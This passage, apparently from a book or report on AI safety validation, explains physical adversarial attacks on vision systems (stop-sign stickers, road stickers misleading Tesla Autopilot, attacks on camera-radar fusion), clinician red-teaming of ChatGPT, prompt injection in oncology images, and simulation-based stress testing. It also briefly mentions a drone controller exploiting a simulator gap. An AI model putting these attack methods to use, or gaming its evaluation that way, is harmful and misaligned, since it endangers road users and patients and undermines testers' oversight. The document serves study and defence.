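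They used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a standard classifier would label it a rifle. The simulated views included the printer's colour errors. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier output "rifle" for 82, some other wrong label for 16 and "turtle" for 2. A baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso was less effective, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso" and 10 labelled "baseball". The classifier identified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

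Two objects are a small sample, but a simulated test of 200 designs gave a similar average, 83%. The attacker generally has to make a more visible change to cover a wider range of views. A pattern that has to work at distances from 5 to 80 metres will usually be bolder than one for a fixed camera. There is also no particular reason to expect the pattern to work in conditions that nobody simulated, such as fog.

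### The stop-sign stickers

The best-known physical attack is on a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined simulated views with photographs of real signs, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. They first let the program alter any part of the sign's face, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, to find the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then confined the alteration to those areas, favoured printable colours, and shaped it like graffiti, which most drivers ignore.

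The stationary test used photographs of the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. With one set of black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier output "Speed Limit 45" for all 15 photographs. A second set, made to look like graffitied words, worked in 10 of the 15.

For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame. With the first set of stickers on the stop sign, it predicted a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of those frames, while it recognised a clean stop sign in every frame tested.

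This result is strong evidence that the classifier could be fooled, but only weak evidence about a car. The researchers had full knowledge of the model, which they had built to recognise 17 kinds of sign and which was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. They also cropped each picture around the sign by hand. When they cropped at random, the model gave the intended label only about 70% of the time, although it was still wrong about 90% of the time. Some of the successes were also narrow. From five feet away at 45 degrees, for example, the model gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

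A car needs a detector to find a sign in the scene before it can classify the sign. A 2017 paper was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved attack that fooled a detector. Simpler methods may also be enough. Researchers at the security company McAfee used a two-inch strip of black tape to make an older Tesla's camera system misread a speed limit by 50 mph.

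### Three stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, attacked the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S running software from 2018. The group had already gained full control of the car's Autopilot computer, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. This access let the group study the system closely, but the lane attack itself needed only markings on the ground.

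Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that a team at Tencent Keen Security Lab found Tesla's lane recognition robust, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines. The team then tried to create a lane where there was none. A passage of its paper, quoted in Nexa's mailing-list post *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, describes how the researchers digitally painted three tiny squares into a picture from the car's camera, and the vision software recognised them as a lane with high confidence. They then put stickers on a real road, which led the car into the lane for oncoming traffic, according to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019).

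The two results are consistent, because a system that has learned to accept faint, broken lines as a lane will also accept other faint marks. SMIRK's developers faced a similar trade-off between missed pedestrians and ghost braking. A tester who only erased lane markings would have reported that the system was robust.

Tesla objected that the researchers had altered the car's surroundings. It also noted, according to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, that drivers have to step in when Autopilot gets something wrong. The first objection is weak, because roads contain plenty of tape, patches and leftover paint that nobody put there as an attack. The second is partly reasonable for a car with an attentive driver, but it doesn't apply to a robotaxi. The demonstration proves that the failure was possible in 2018, but it doesn't show how often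 the failure would occur, and it is poor evidence about a Tesla sold today.

### Current cars and combined sensors

Attacks that work on researchers' own models often fail on the cars people buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 combinations had no effect.

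Many cars also combine cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses, and recent research has turned to these combinations. *SoK* (2025), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", traces attacks on sensors through the whole vehicle, and *SoK* (2026) treats combined sensors as the emerging target. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies one common pairing. These papers draw on work that goes well beyond stickers, including lasers aimed at lidar, false traffic signs injected through a camera's colour filter, and a lens that distorts a camera's estimate of distance.

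Whether a second sensor makes an attack harder depends on how the car combines the two sensors and on what the attacker wants. SMIRK brakes only if the radar and the camera agree, so an attacker has to fool both to make it brake for nothing, but only one to make it miss a pedestrian.

Suppose that an attack on the camera works on 40% of passes and an attack on the radar on 25%, independently. If the attacker tries both at once, the car brakes for nothing on

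0.40 × 0.25 = 10%

of passes. With the same success rates for attacks that hide a pedestrian, it misses her on

1 − (0.60 × 0.75) = 55%

of them. That is worse than with the camera alone. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian has the opposite problem, with 55% for false braking and 10% for a miss.

The independence assumption overstates the car's safety. A single object, such as the radar-reflecting cardboard with a picture on it from the earlier threat model, can sometimes fool both sensors. Someone who can create false lidar points might also place them in line with a real vehicle that the camera has already detected, so that the sensors appear to agree. And many newer systems pass all the signals to a single network that learns how to weigh them, so no simple rule describes how they combine. Testers have to attack the combined system because results for each sensor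 alone may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Stress tests of medical images

The digital version of the attack is more realistic in a hospital than on a road. A scan usually travels from the scanner to the model as a file, so a calculated change doesn't have to survive printing, distance or sunlight. But anyone who can alter that file may also be able to alter the written report, which is simpler.

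Ordinary variation, such as a nurse holding the camera at a different angle or a clinic buying a new lamp, is probably the more common problem. A stress test deliberately applies such changes and checks whether the diagnosis stays the same. Unlike an accuracy test, it does not require anyone to know the correct diagnosis. If a model labels a mole benign in a photograph but malignant when the photograph is rotated by 90 degrees, at least one answer is wrong.

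In *Stress Testing Reveals Gaps in Clinic Readiness of Image-Based Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models*, Young and colleagues (2021) stress-tested models that had matched dermatologists at recognising melanoma. The models' predictions were inconsistent across repeated photographs of the same mole. Simple changes such as rotation caused false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of the lesions, depending on the data set. Because these errors occurred without an attacker or any use of gradients, they are more worrying than a higher error rate from a calculated attack.

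Testers need a doctor's help to choose which changes to make to the images, because some changes alter the correct diagnosis. Rotating a photograph of a mole doesn't, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the right, which is a real though rare condition. Darkening an X-ray can hide the faint line that reveals a collapsed lung. These tests also check only whether the model's answers stay consistent, so a model that labels every mole benign would pass them all.

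### Clinicians as red teamers

Testing language models requires a different approach, because it often takes a clinician to judge whether a medical answer is harmful. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and engineers at Stanford for *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. Each table had at least one person with medical training and one with technical training. Participants received invented patient notes and wrote difficult requests like those they might make at work, such as asking the model to summarise a note or propose a treatment.

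The organisers ran 376 requests through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023, and later through GPT-4o, collecting 1,504 responses in total. Two medically trained reviewers judged each response, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers marked a response as inappropriate if it could harm a patient, revealed private information, contained a factual error or showed bias.

In total, 303 responses (20.1%) were inappropriate. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate at 25.8% and GPT-4 the lowest at 16.5%, with GPT-4o at 20.4%. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors. Reviewers judged that 71 responses, just under 5% of the total, could have harmed a patient who followed them.

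Some of the errors were easy to spot, as when GPT-3.5 gave 30 November, instead of a date in early June, as the due date of a pregnant patient whose last period began on 1 September. Others took time to check. GPT-4 correctly cited three real papers for its advice on joint pain, but none of them supported the advice.

The way participants asked also mattered. When they asked whether it was acceptable to leave health information in a public place, the models answered no. But when a participant asked GPT-4 for a letter telling a man he had brain cancer, to be left in his workplace lobby, it wrote the letter. Testing only whether a model can state a rule would have missed this failure.

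Participants also repeated requests, changing only the patient's race, gender or name. In one case, the treatment plan after a fall included pain relief for a White patient but not for a Black patient. Like rotating a photograph, this test gives clear evidence because the medical facts stay the same.

The 20.1% rate depends on the participants' skill as well as on the models, because participants chose requests they expected to cause trouble. It therefore doesn't measure how often the models err in ordinary use. All the requests were in English and came from a single event. The models are also several generations old, so the method and the published requests are the more lasting results. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found red teaming in seven of its included studies, so others have taken up the approach.

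Developers can rerun the same requests on each new version, but they need to interpret changes carefully. In 81 cases, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response and a newer version did not, while at least one newer version responded appropriately to 85 of the 97 requests that GPT-3.5 had failed. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because each version answered each request only once and a language model can answer the same question differently on another try. Running each request ten times per version would help to separate real changes from chance.

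The organisers told participants not to insert commands that nobody would use in real medical care, so the exercise does not show how models respond to deliberate manipulation. Text placed in a scene or a record can redirect models that read language, as Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) found for medical images in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Vision Language Models in Oncology*. A hospital whose model reads referral letters or scanned documents from outside needs a separate test for inserted text, with a threat model that covers everyone who can write in those letters or documents.

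## Searching for failures of a whole system in simulation

A single misread image rarely causes an accident, because a collision develops over several seconds while the car, its driver and everyone nearby react to each other. Testers therefore have to search through sequences of events to find out how a whole system fails. They do most of this in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and a computer can run thousands of encounters overnight.

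Corso and colleagues describe the problem in terms of a system, an environment, a safety property and an adversary. In aviation, the system might be the software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The environment is everything around that software, including the pilots and the other aircraft. The safety property is the separation rule mentioned earlier, and breaking it counts as a near mid-air collision:

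always: not (d_h < 500 feet and d_v < 100 feet)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft. Two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally satisfy the property if one is 1,000 feet above the other.

The adversary is again a search program. It picks a sequence of disturbances, x, with one disturbance for each time step, such as a pilot's decision to start turning at second 12. The resulting flight paths are f(x). The likelihood of the sequence, p(x), comes from a model of normal operation that engineers build from recorded data or expert judgement.

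A property of this kind suits testing because one recorded run can refute it. No recording could refute the claim that an aircraft will eventually reach its destination, since the aircraft might still arrive after the recording ends. If the claim includes a deadline, a recording that runs past the deadline can refute it.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

Testers can set the search three different tasks. Falsification means finding any disturbances that break the property:

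find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

where ψ is the set of all runs that satisfy the property. One such run proves that the simulated system can fail. It doesn't show how often that will happen, and no system could have prevented some of these failures. For example, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment. Some testers therefore penalise the search for making other road users break traffic laws. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system is safe, because it has tried only some of the possible sequences.

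Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure that normal operation is most likely to produce:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

Knowing the most likely failure helps developers decide what to fix first. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that its probability is an upper limit on that of any other failure. But the limit applies to each failure separately, and the total risk can be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, ten million others that are half as likely add up to a risk of 0.5%. The limit also holds only if the search found the most likely failure overall. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search may stop at a failure that is only the most likely among similar ones.

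Failure probability estimation asks how often the system fails in normal operation:

P_fail = E[ 1 if f(x) ∉ ψ, otherwise 0 ], with x drawn from p

This estimate matters most for certification, but testers can't use it to explain any particular failure, and its accuracy depends on the model p. If real pilots turn sharply twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many simulations the testers run.

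The first two tasks go much faster if the search uses a score that separates close calls from uneventful flights. Testers therefore usually score each run by its miss distance, the smallest straight-line distance between the two aircraft during the run. This score is only a guide. For example, two aircraft are closer when one is 150 feet directly above the other than when they are 450 feet apart at the same height, but only the second pair violates the property.

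### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. One round works like this:

1. The simulator starts an encounter from fixed positions.
2. At each time step, the search program picks a disturbance and the simulator moves everything forward.
3. The program receives the logarithm of that disturbance's likelihood as a reward.
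4. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus R if the run broke the safety property. If not, it loses points equal to the miss distance d.
5. The program uses the total to decide which disturbances to try in the next round.

The total reward is therefore

Σ log p(xₜ) + R, if the system failed

Σ log p(xₜ) − d, if it did not

Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is also the most likely. If R is zero, a calm flight with a log-likelihood of −20, in which the aircraft miss each other by 2,000 feet, scores −2,020. A near collision after bizarre turns might score −60, and one after fairly ordinary turns −30. The program first learns to cause failures, and then to cause them with increasingly ordinary behaviour. This works only if the penalty for missing is large enough to outweigh the difference in likelihood.

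Lee and colleagues used a learning method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of possible futures. At each branch, the program picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the average reward from this choice so far, N is the number of times the program has reached this point, and n is the number of times it has made this choice there. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. After 100 visits, the square root is about 2.1 for a choice the program has tried once and 0.3 for one it has tried 50 times. The program therefore keeps trying choices it has rarely made instead of settling on the first failure it finds.

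The collision-avoidance software was a finished program whose internal state was inaccessible, so the search couldn't save a promising moment and return to it. Lee and colleagues instead had the search choose random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there, and developers can reproduce a failure exactly. The method needs no other access to the system, so a carmaker could use it on a supplier's software without seeing the code.

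### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS system that large airliners carry to prevent mid-air collisions. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, the software tells the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Its designers computed its decisions in advance with an optimisation program instead of writing rules by hand. ACAS X is therefore not a neural network, but the search treats it as a black box in any case.

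The simulated pilots followed every instruction exactly, responding five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled what they did the rest of the time. The likelihoods came from a statistical model based on radar records of American air traffic.

The search tried 2,000 simulated flights for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. Lee and colleagues also ran random testing for the same computing time, and it found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then looked for the worst continuation.

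Most of the near collisions had more than one cause. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot reacted. In one of these, the software told a pilot to climb, but by the time he responded, his aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. In other cases, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended quickly, or a pilot flew the wrong way before obeying. Sometimes one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just before passing it.

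Lee and colleagues considered these situations extremely rare in real flying. Some are probably even rarer than in the model, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots about nearby traffic. But the simulator also had perfect sensors and pilots who never ignored an instruction for long, so the search couldn't have found a collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or a pilot who refused to climb. Designers could prevent some of the sudden-dive collisions by making ACAS X intervene earlier, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts.

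The most useful finding came from encounters with three aircraft, where the search found near collisions in 25 of 100. Aircraft with ACAS X agree in pairs which one will climb and which will descend. If one aircraft receives contradictory messages from the other two, it normally stays level and they fly around it. In some encounters, however, all three received contradictory messages. The software gave all three the same instruction, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

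This was a flaw in the design, whereas many of the other cases depended on very unlucky flying. The ACAS X developers already knew about it and were working on it. The search program found the flaw without any information about it, which is some evidence that the method works.

### Where the new system is worse than the old one

A new version can be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and fed both the same seeds. The search's reward included a bonus if ACAS X failed and a penalty of the same size if TCAS failed.

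The search covered 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each, 27,000 in total. In 28 of these runs, ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS didn't. When the two systems were swapped, the search found 39 runs in which only TCAS had a near collision. Runs from the same starting situation can be nearly identical, so it may be fairer to count the situations that produced these failures, which were 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS.

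To show how much safer ACAS X is, Lee and colleagues cite random simulations reported by the FAA, the largest with about 75 million encounters. In these simulations, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. Neither of the earlier counts measures this reduction.

The side-by-side search helps explain where ACAS X performs worse than TCAS. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one example, each aircraft was moving vertically towards the other at more than 70 feet per second, fast enough to cover 350 feet before its pilot reacted. They passed each other in altitude, and ACAS X then strengthened its original instruction, which brought them back together.

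TCAS had a different weakness. In one encounter it reversed its instructions while the pilots were still responding to the previous ones, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before coming too close to each other.

A carmaker could use the same method whenever a supplier retrains a pedestrian detector. The search would look for situations in which the simulated car hits someone when it uses the new version but not when it uses the old one. Such failures could go unnoticed if the new version has a better average score.

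### From chosen tests to a failure rate

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from tests that deliberately include more dangerous cases than normal operation would produce. Each failure counts as a fraction of one, and the fraction is smaller the more the tests over-represent that kind of case.

Let F(x) be the chance that an encounter of type x ends in failure. The true failure rate is the average over normal operation:

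P_fail = Σ p(x) × F(x)

Suppose that the testers draw encounters from a different distribution q, which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P_fail = Σ q(x) × [ p(x) / q(x) ] × F(x)

But the sum is now an average over encounters drawn from q, with each failure multiplied by a weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x). After n runs, the estimate is

P_fail ≈ (sum of the weights of the runs that failed) / n

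For example, suppose that 0.1% of encounters are hard, that the system fails in 1% of those, and that it never fails in the rest. The true failure rate is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. The testers now make half of their encounters hard. They see a failure in 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% of runs, or once every 200 runs. Each failure has a weight of

0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

and the estimate comes out at 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00001, the same as the true rate.

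About 100 failures are enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 20%. Finding that many takes 20,000 runs with this method, compared with ten million with random testing.

### A kind of failure that nobody samples

The mathematics works only if the testers sample every kind of encounter that can fail. Suppose that there is also a rare type in which an aircraft transmits the wrong altitude. It makes up 1 in 10,000 encounters, and the system fails in half of them. This adds

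0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005

to the true rate, which is now 6 in 100,000. If the testers' simulator can't produce wrong altitudes, their estimate stays at 1 in 100,000. More runs will only make them more confident in a number that is six times too low.

Sampling the rare type too seldom also makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose it comes up once in a million test runs, so its weight is 0.0001 / 0.000001 = 100. A tester who does 20,000 runs has about a 98% chance of never seeing it and will again report about 1 in 100,000. If it comes up and the system fails, the estimate rises by 100 / 20,000, or 1 in 200. The method is unbiased, meaning that the estimates would be correct on average over many studies, but nearly every study would report a rate that is much too low, and a few would report one that is far too high.

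Testers can reduce this risk by spending some of their runs on unfamiliar cases instead of concentrating on known failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that fits a quick statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick new tests that explore uncertain areas, refine the boundary between success and failure, or sample likely failures. On an artificial problem with two separate regions of failure, refining the boundary alone gave an estimate of the failure probability that was wrong by 94% on average after 90 tests. Using all three kinds of test reduced the average error to 4%.

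Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's front camera. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated pictures, but its estimated failure rate in normal operation was 0.58%. Random testing would have produced about six failures in the same number of runs. The engineers could see from the failures where the network was weak and judge from the estimated rate how much that mattered for ordinary landings.

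The 0.58% estimate depends heavily on what Moss and colleagues assumed about ordinary landings, such as that the angle of descent usually stays within about half a degree of three degrees. They acknowledge that recorded flight data would give a more realistic figure. The final calculation also used the statistical model's predictions instead of running the network again, so the estimate leaves out any failure region the model missed. The search didn't cover roll angle, time of day or weather. The method's developers were nevertheless using it to supplement the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

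### Predicting failures from weaker versions

Importance sampling requires some idea of which cases are dangerous, but a good system may fail too rarely to show which ones are. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues got around this by training the second network described in the first section on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same system. It outputs f(x), the predicted chance of failure from starting condition x.

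In the median case, finding a failure this way took 198 times fewer attempts than random testing for a simulated racing car and 3,100 times fewer for the simulated humanoid. For the humanoid, the search took about six minutes instead of 77 hours. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was about 61 times faster than random testing.

Estimating the failure rate was harder. Sampling only the most dangerous condition would leave out every other way to fail, so Uesato and colleagues sampled conditions in proportion to

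p(x) × √f(x)

They proved that using the square root of the predicted chance of failure gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. If two conditions are equally common and one has a 1% chance of failure and the other 0.01%, the program tests the first only ten times as often, although it is a hundred times as likely to lead to failure. Each failure is then weighted to correct for how often the program tested that condition.

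Estimating the racing car's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 runs instead of 11,000. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold improvements are much smaller than those for finding a single failure. A company that advertises a thousandfold faster search should therefore specify whether it means finding one failure or estimating the failure rate.

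The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in similar ways. That is plausible for a humanoid that loses its balance from awkward starting positions and gradually gets better at recovering. It's less plausible if the system learns a new trick late in training, such as exploiting a gap in the simulator's collision checks, as the drone controller did in the section on treating a model as an opponent. An early version would provide no examples of the resulting crash.

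Uesato and colleagues partly guarded against this. For the humanoid, the predictor assigns higher risk to conditions unlike its training data, so those conditions still get tested. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of runs needed. Most importantly, they checked their estimates against as many as 20 million random runs. The method passed, but nobody could run that check on a system that fails once in a billion runs, where such methods would be most useful.

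### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Other drivers keep making new decisions around a car in traffic, whereas a humanoid's starting position is chosen only once. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to test a self-driving car. This was difficult because dangerous events are so rare in ordinary driving that a learning program gets very little useful information from it.

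They solved this by deleting the uneventful moments from the training data and joining the remaining ones. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in. In another, the car swerved to avoid a vehicle that had cut in and hit one in the next lane.

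To estimate a crash rate, the trained traffic also has to allow correct weights. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all the decisions in it:

w = [p(u₁)/q(u₁)] × [p(u₂)/q(u₂)] × … × [p(u_T)/q(u_T)]

where each u is a manoeuvre by the surrounding traffic. If the program altered the behaviour of every vehicle ten times a second, this product would vary wildly from one drive to the next, and a few drives would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore let all vehicles drive as recorded traffic does, except that one chosen vehicle occasionally makes a hostile manoeuvre. Most factors in the product are then exactly 1. If the program makes one cut-in 100 times as likely as usual and a later one 50 times as likely, a crash that follows both has a weight of 1 in 5,000.

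In a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, which the team confirmed with 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic. The types and severity of the crashes also matched.

These are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

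| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 kilometres, three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Busy German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track and reacted to virtual vehicles. The figures for the 25 million ordinary tests on the track are calculated, because nobody drove those tests.

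The agreement between the weighted and ordinary rates is strong evidence that the method works inside the simulator, but it doesn't show that the simulated traffic matches real roads. The study varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so weather, for example, contributed nothing to the estimated crash rate. And because only one vehicle at a time is deliberately hostile, a crash that needs two hostile drivers can occur only when the second drives that way by chance. Each such crash would have an unusually large weight, but testers would see them rarely and might well see none in only 117 or 156 tests.

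Shuo Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the approach could also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems, but the experiments covered only cars. A team testing a surgical robot would first need the equivalent of the traffic data, a detailed record of how operations normally go and how often each complication occurs.

### Scenarios written by language models

All these searches cover only the possibilities that someone has built into the simulator. A program that controls only the pilots' turns, for example, cannot reveal what happens when a bird blocks an altitude sensor. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 uses language models to widen the range of possibilities.

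Typically, a language model reads accident reports or traffic rules and writes a scenario as a script that a driving simulator can run. For example, a mattress falls off a lorry, the car behind it brakes, and a motorcyclist swerves around both. The results go back to the model, which revises the script to make the situation harder. Some researchers have the model choose only which nearby vehicle should drive dangerously, and use a conventional search program to find its exact path. This division of labour makes sense because language models can suggest many things that might go wrong on a road, but are poor at calculating when a vehicle must change lanes so that another driver cannot avoid a collision.

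The main advantage of using a language model to write test scenarios is variety, since an engineer can describe a concern in one sentence and get ten versions of it in a few minutes. However, some scripts won't run, and others run but contain impossible events, such as a lorry that stops instantly from 80 km/h. Language models are also trained on far more text about famous accidents than about ordinary ones, so they may produce many versions of a well-known crash and neglect an ordinary junction where a hedge blocks the view.

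These scenarios also don't come with a value for p(x). A language model can calculate how likely a sentence is as text, but that has little to do with how often the event it describes happens on a road. If a car crashes in 60 of 100 generated scenarios, the testers have shown that it isn't safe in those situations, but they can't turn the 60% into an accident rate without p(x) to weight each scenario.

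Testers can still use such scenarios to fill the gap in importance sampling. Suppose a language model suggests a mattress on the road and the car drives into it. The testers can look up how often drivers report large objects on the road, add such events to their model of normal driving, and include them in their test distribution. They can then sample a kind of failure they would otherwise have left out, and estimate how often it happens from road data.

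## Whether a failure found in testing is real

A search program that can put a mattress on the road can also put one in mid-air, and the resulting crash will still count as a failure. Engineers can't repair everything on a long list of failures, so they need to know which ones matter. Testers have to check that a failure is valid, meaning that the system under test caused it, on an input that could occur, and that it doesn't come from a fault in the simulator or the test generator. They also have to check whether the model's error makes the whole system fail, since it may do no harm once the model is part of a car, and whether anyone would exploit it, since some failures would happen only if somebody deliberately caused them.

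### Altered images that no longer show a 5

Test generators for image classifiers usually start from an image with a known label, such as a handwritten 5, and alter it until the model gives a different answer. The generator then records a failure, on the assumption that the image still shows a 5. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, hired 220 people through an online marketplace to check that assumption. Two people labeled each image or answered that it didn't belong to the task.

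The researchers counted an image as valid if people could confidently give it one of the task's labels, whether or not it looked realistic. For example, a photograph of a dog covered in digital noise can be valid even though no working camera would produce it.

The study covered five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images like those in its training data. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves the lines. Each generator started from a 5 and made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that the classifier got "wrong". All except DeepJanus also made 20 photographs, starting from a pizza.

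In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that still showed the original 5 or pizza:

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
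| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

The generators were much better at producing recognisable images than at keeping the label. Sinvad's house-number images are the clearest example. The two assessors agreed on 74 of its 100 supposed failures and judged 67 of those valid, but they still saw a 5 in only about six of the 67. The other 61 or so had turned into different digits, so a classifier that answered something other than 5 hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

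These percentages exclude images on which the two assessors disagreed, including a quarter to a third of the house numbers. These images were probably the hardest to read, so the true share of valid images may be lower. Untrained people can judge a digit, but checking altered chest X-rays would take radiologists, who might well disagree too.

Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that do this checking automatically. Each trains a network to compress and rebuild images like those in the classifier's training set, then rejects any image the network rebuilds badly. Their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time on average, but they did much worse on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. Of the 75 digits that people had accepted, one program rejected 65 and the other rejected 60. Both programs accepted all 18 digits that people had rejected.

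The training digits all had black backgrounds, so even a legible digit on a grey background was unlike the network's training data. DeepXplore had also made some images almost black, and these are presumably easy to rebuild because they contain so little. On photographs, both programs accepted every image, including six that people had rejected.

The programs measure how closely an image resembles the training data, which is a poor test of validity when the aim is to find gaps in that data. A similar check in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, made it miss a construction worker far more often.

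### Why better systems can have a larger share of invalid failures

Riccio and Tonella also cite their earlier study, which found that failures were more likely to be invalid when the generator tested a high-quality system than when it tested a low-quality one. Simple arithmetic can produce this counterintuitive result.

Suppose that a generator makes 1,000 altered 5s, and that 50 of them have turned into 6s. Both a weak and a strong classifier answer "6" for those 50, and the generator wrongly records 50 failures. The weak classifier also gets 200 of the 950 remaining 5s wrong, while the strong one gets only 10 wrong. The invalid shares are then

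weak classifier: 50 / (50 + 200) = 20%

strong classifier: 50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 83%

The search can make this worse. A small alteration is often enough to fool a weak classifier, and the program stops there. If the classifier is strong, the program keeps altering the image, and large alterations are the most likely to turn a 5 into something else.

The raw counts also understate the improvement. The total falls 76%, from 250 to 60, while genuine failures fall 95%, from 200 to 10. If the developers retrain the strong classifier on all 60 images with their original labels, five out of six will train it to classify a 6 as a 5.

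Driving tests can have the same problem, because as a car improves, the crashes that a search still finds may increasingly be ones that no car could avoid. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs

8.3 × 0.5 + 8.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 9.1 metres

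to stop, so it hits her. At 20 km/h it would need about 5 metres. The braking system hasn't failed in the first case, but whoever set the speed may have, if a parked lorry was blocking the view. Testers should do this calculation before they blame the detector.

People can also judge traffic scenes, though their answers are harder to interpret than those for digits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a language model to invent a threat to the car and a search program to move the surrounding traffic to make the threat harder to escape. They showed 40 videos of these scenarios to 30 licensed drivers, who rated their plausibility at 4.77 out of 5 on average. All 40 showed generated scenarios, so it isn't clear how much lower the drivers would have rated an impossible one. A plausible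 scene can also be extremely rare.

### From the simulator to the road

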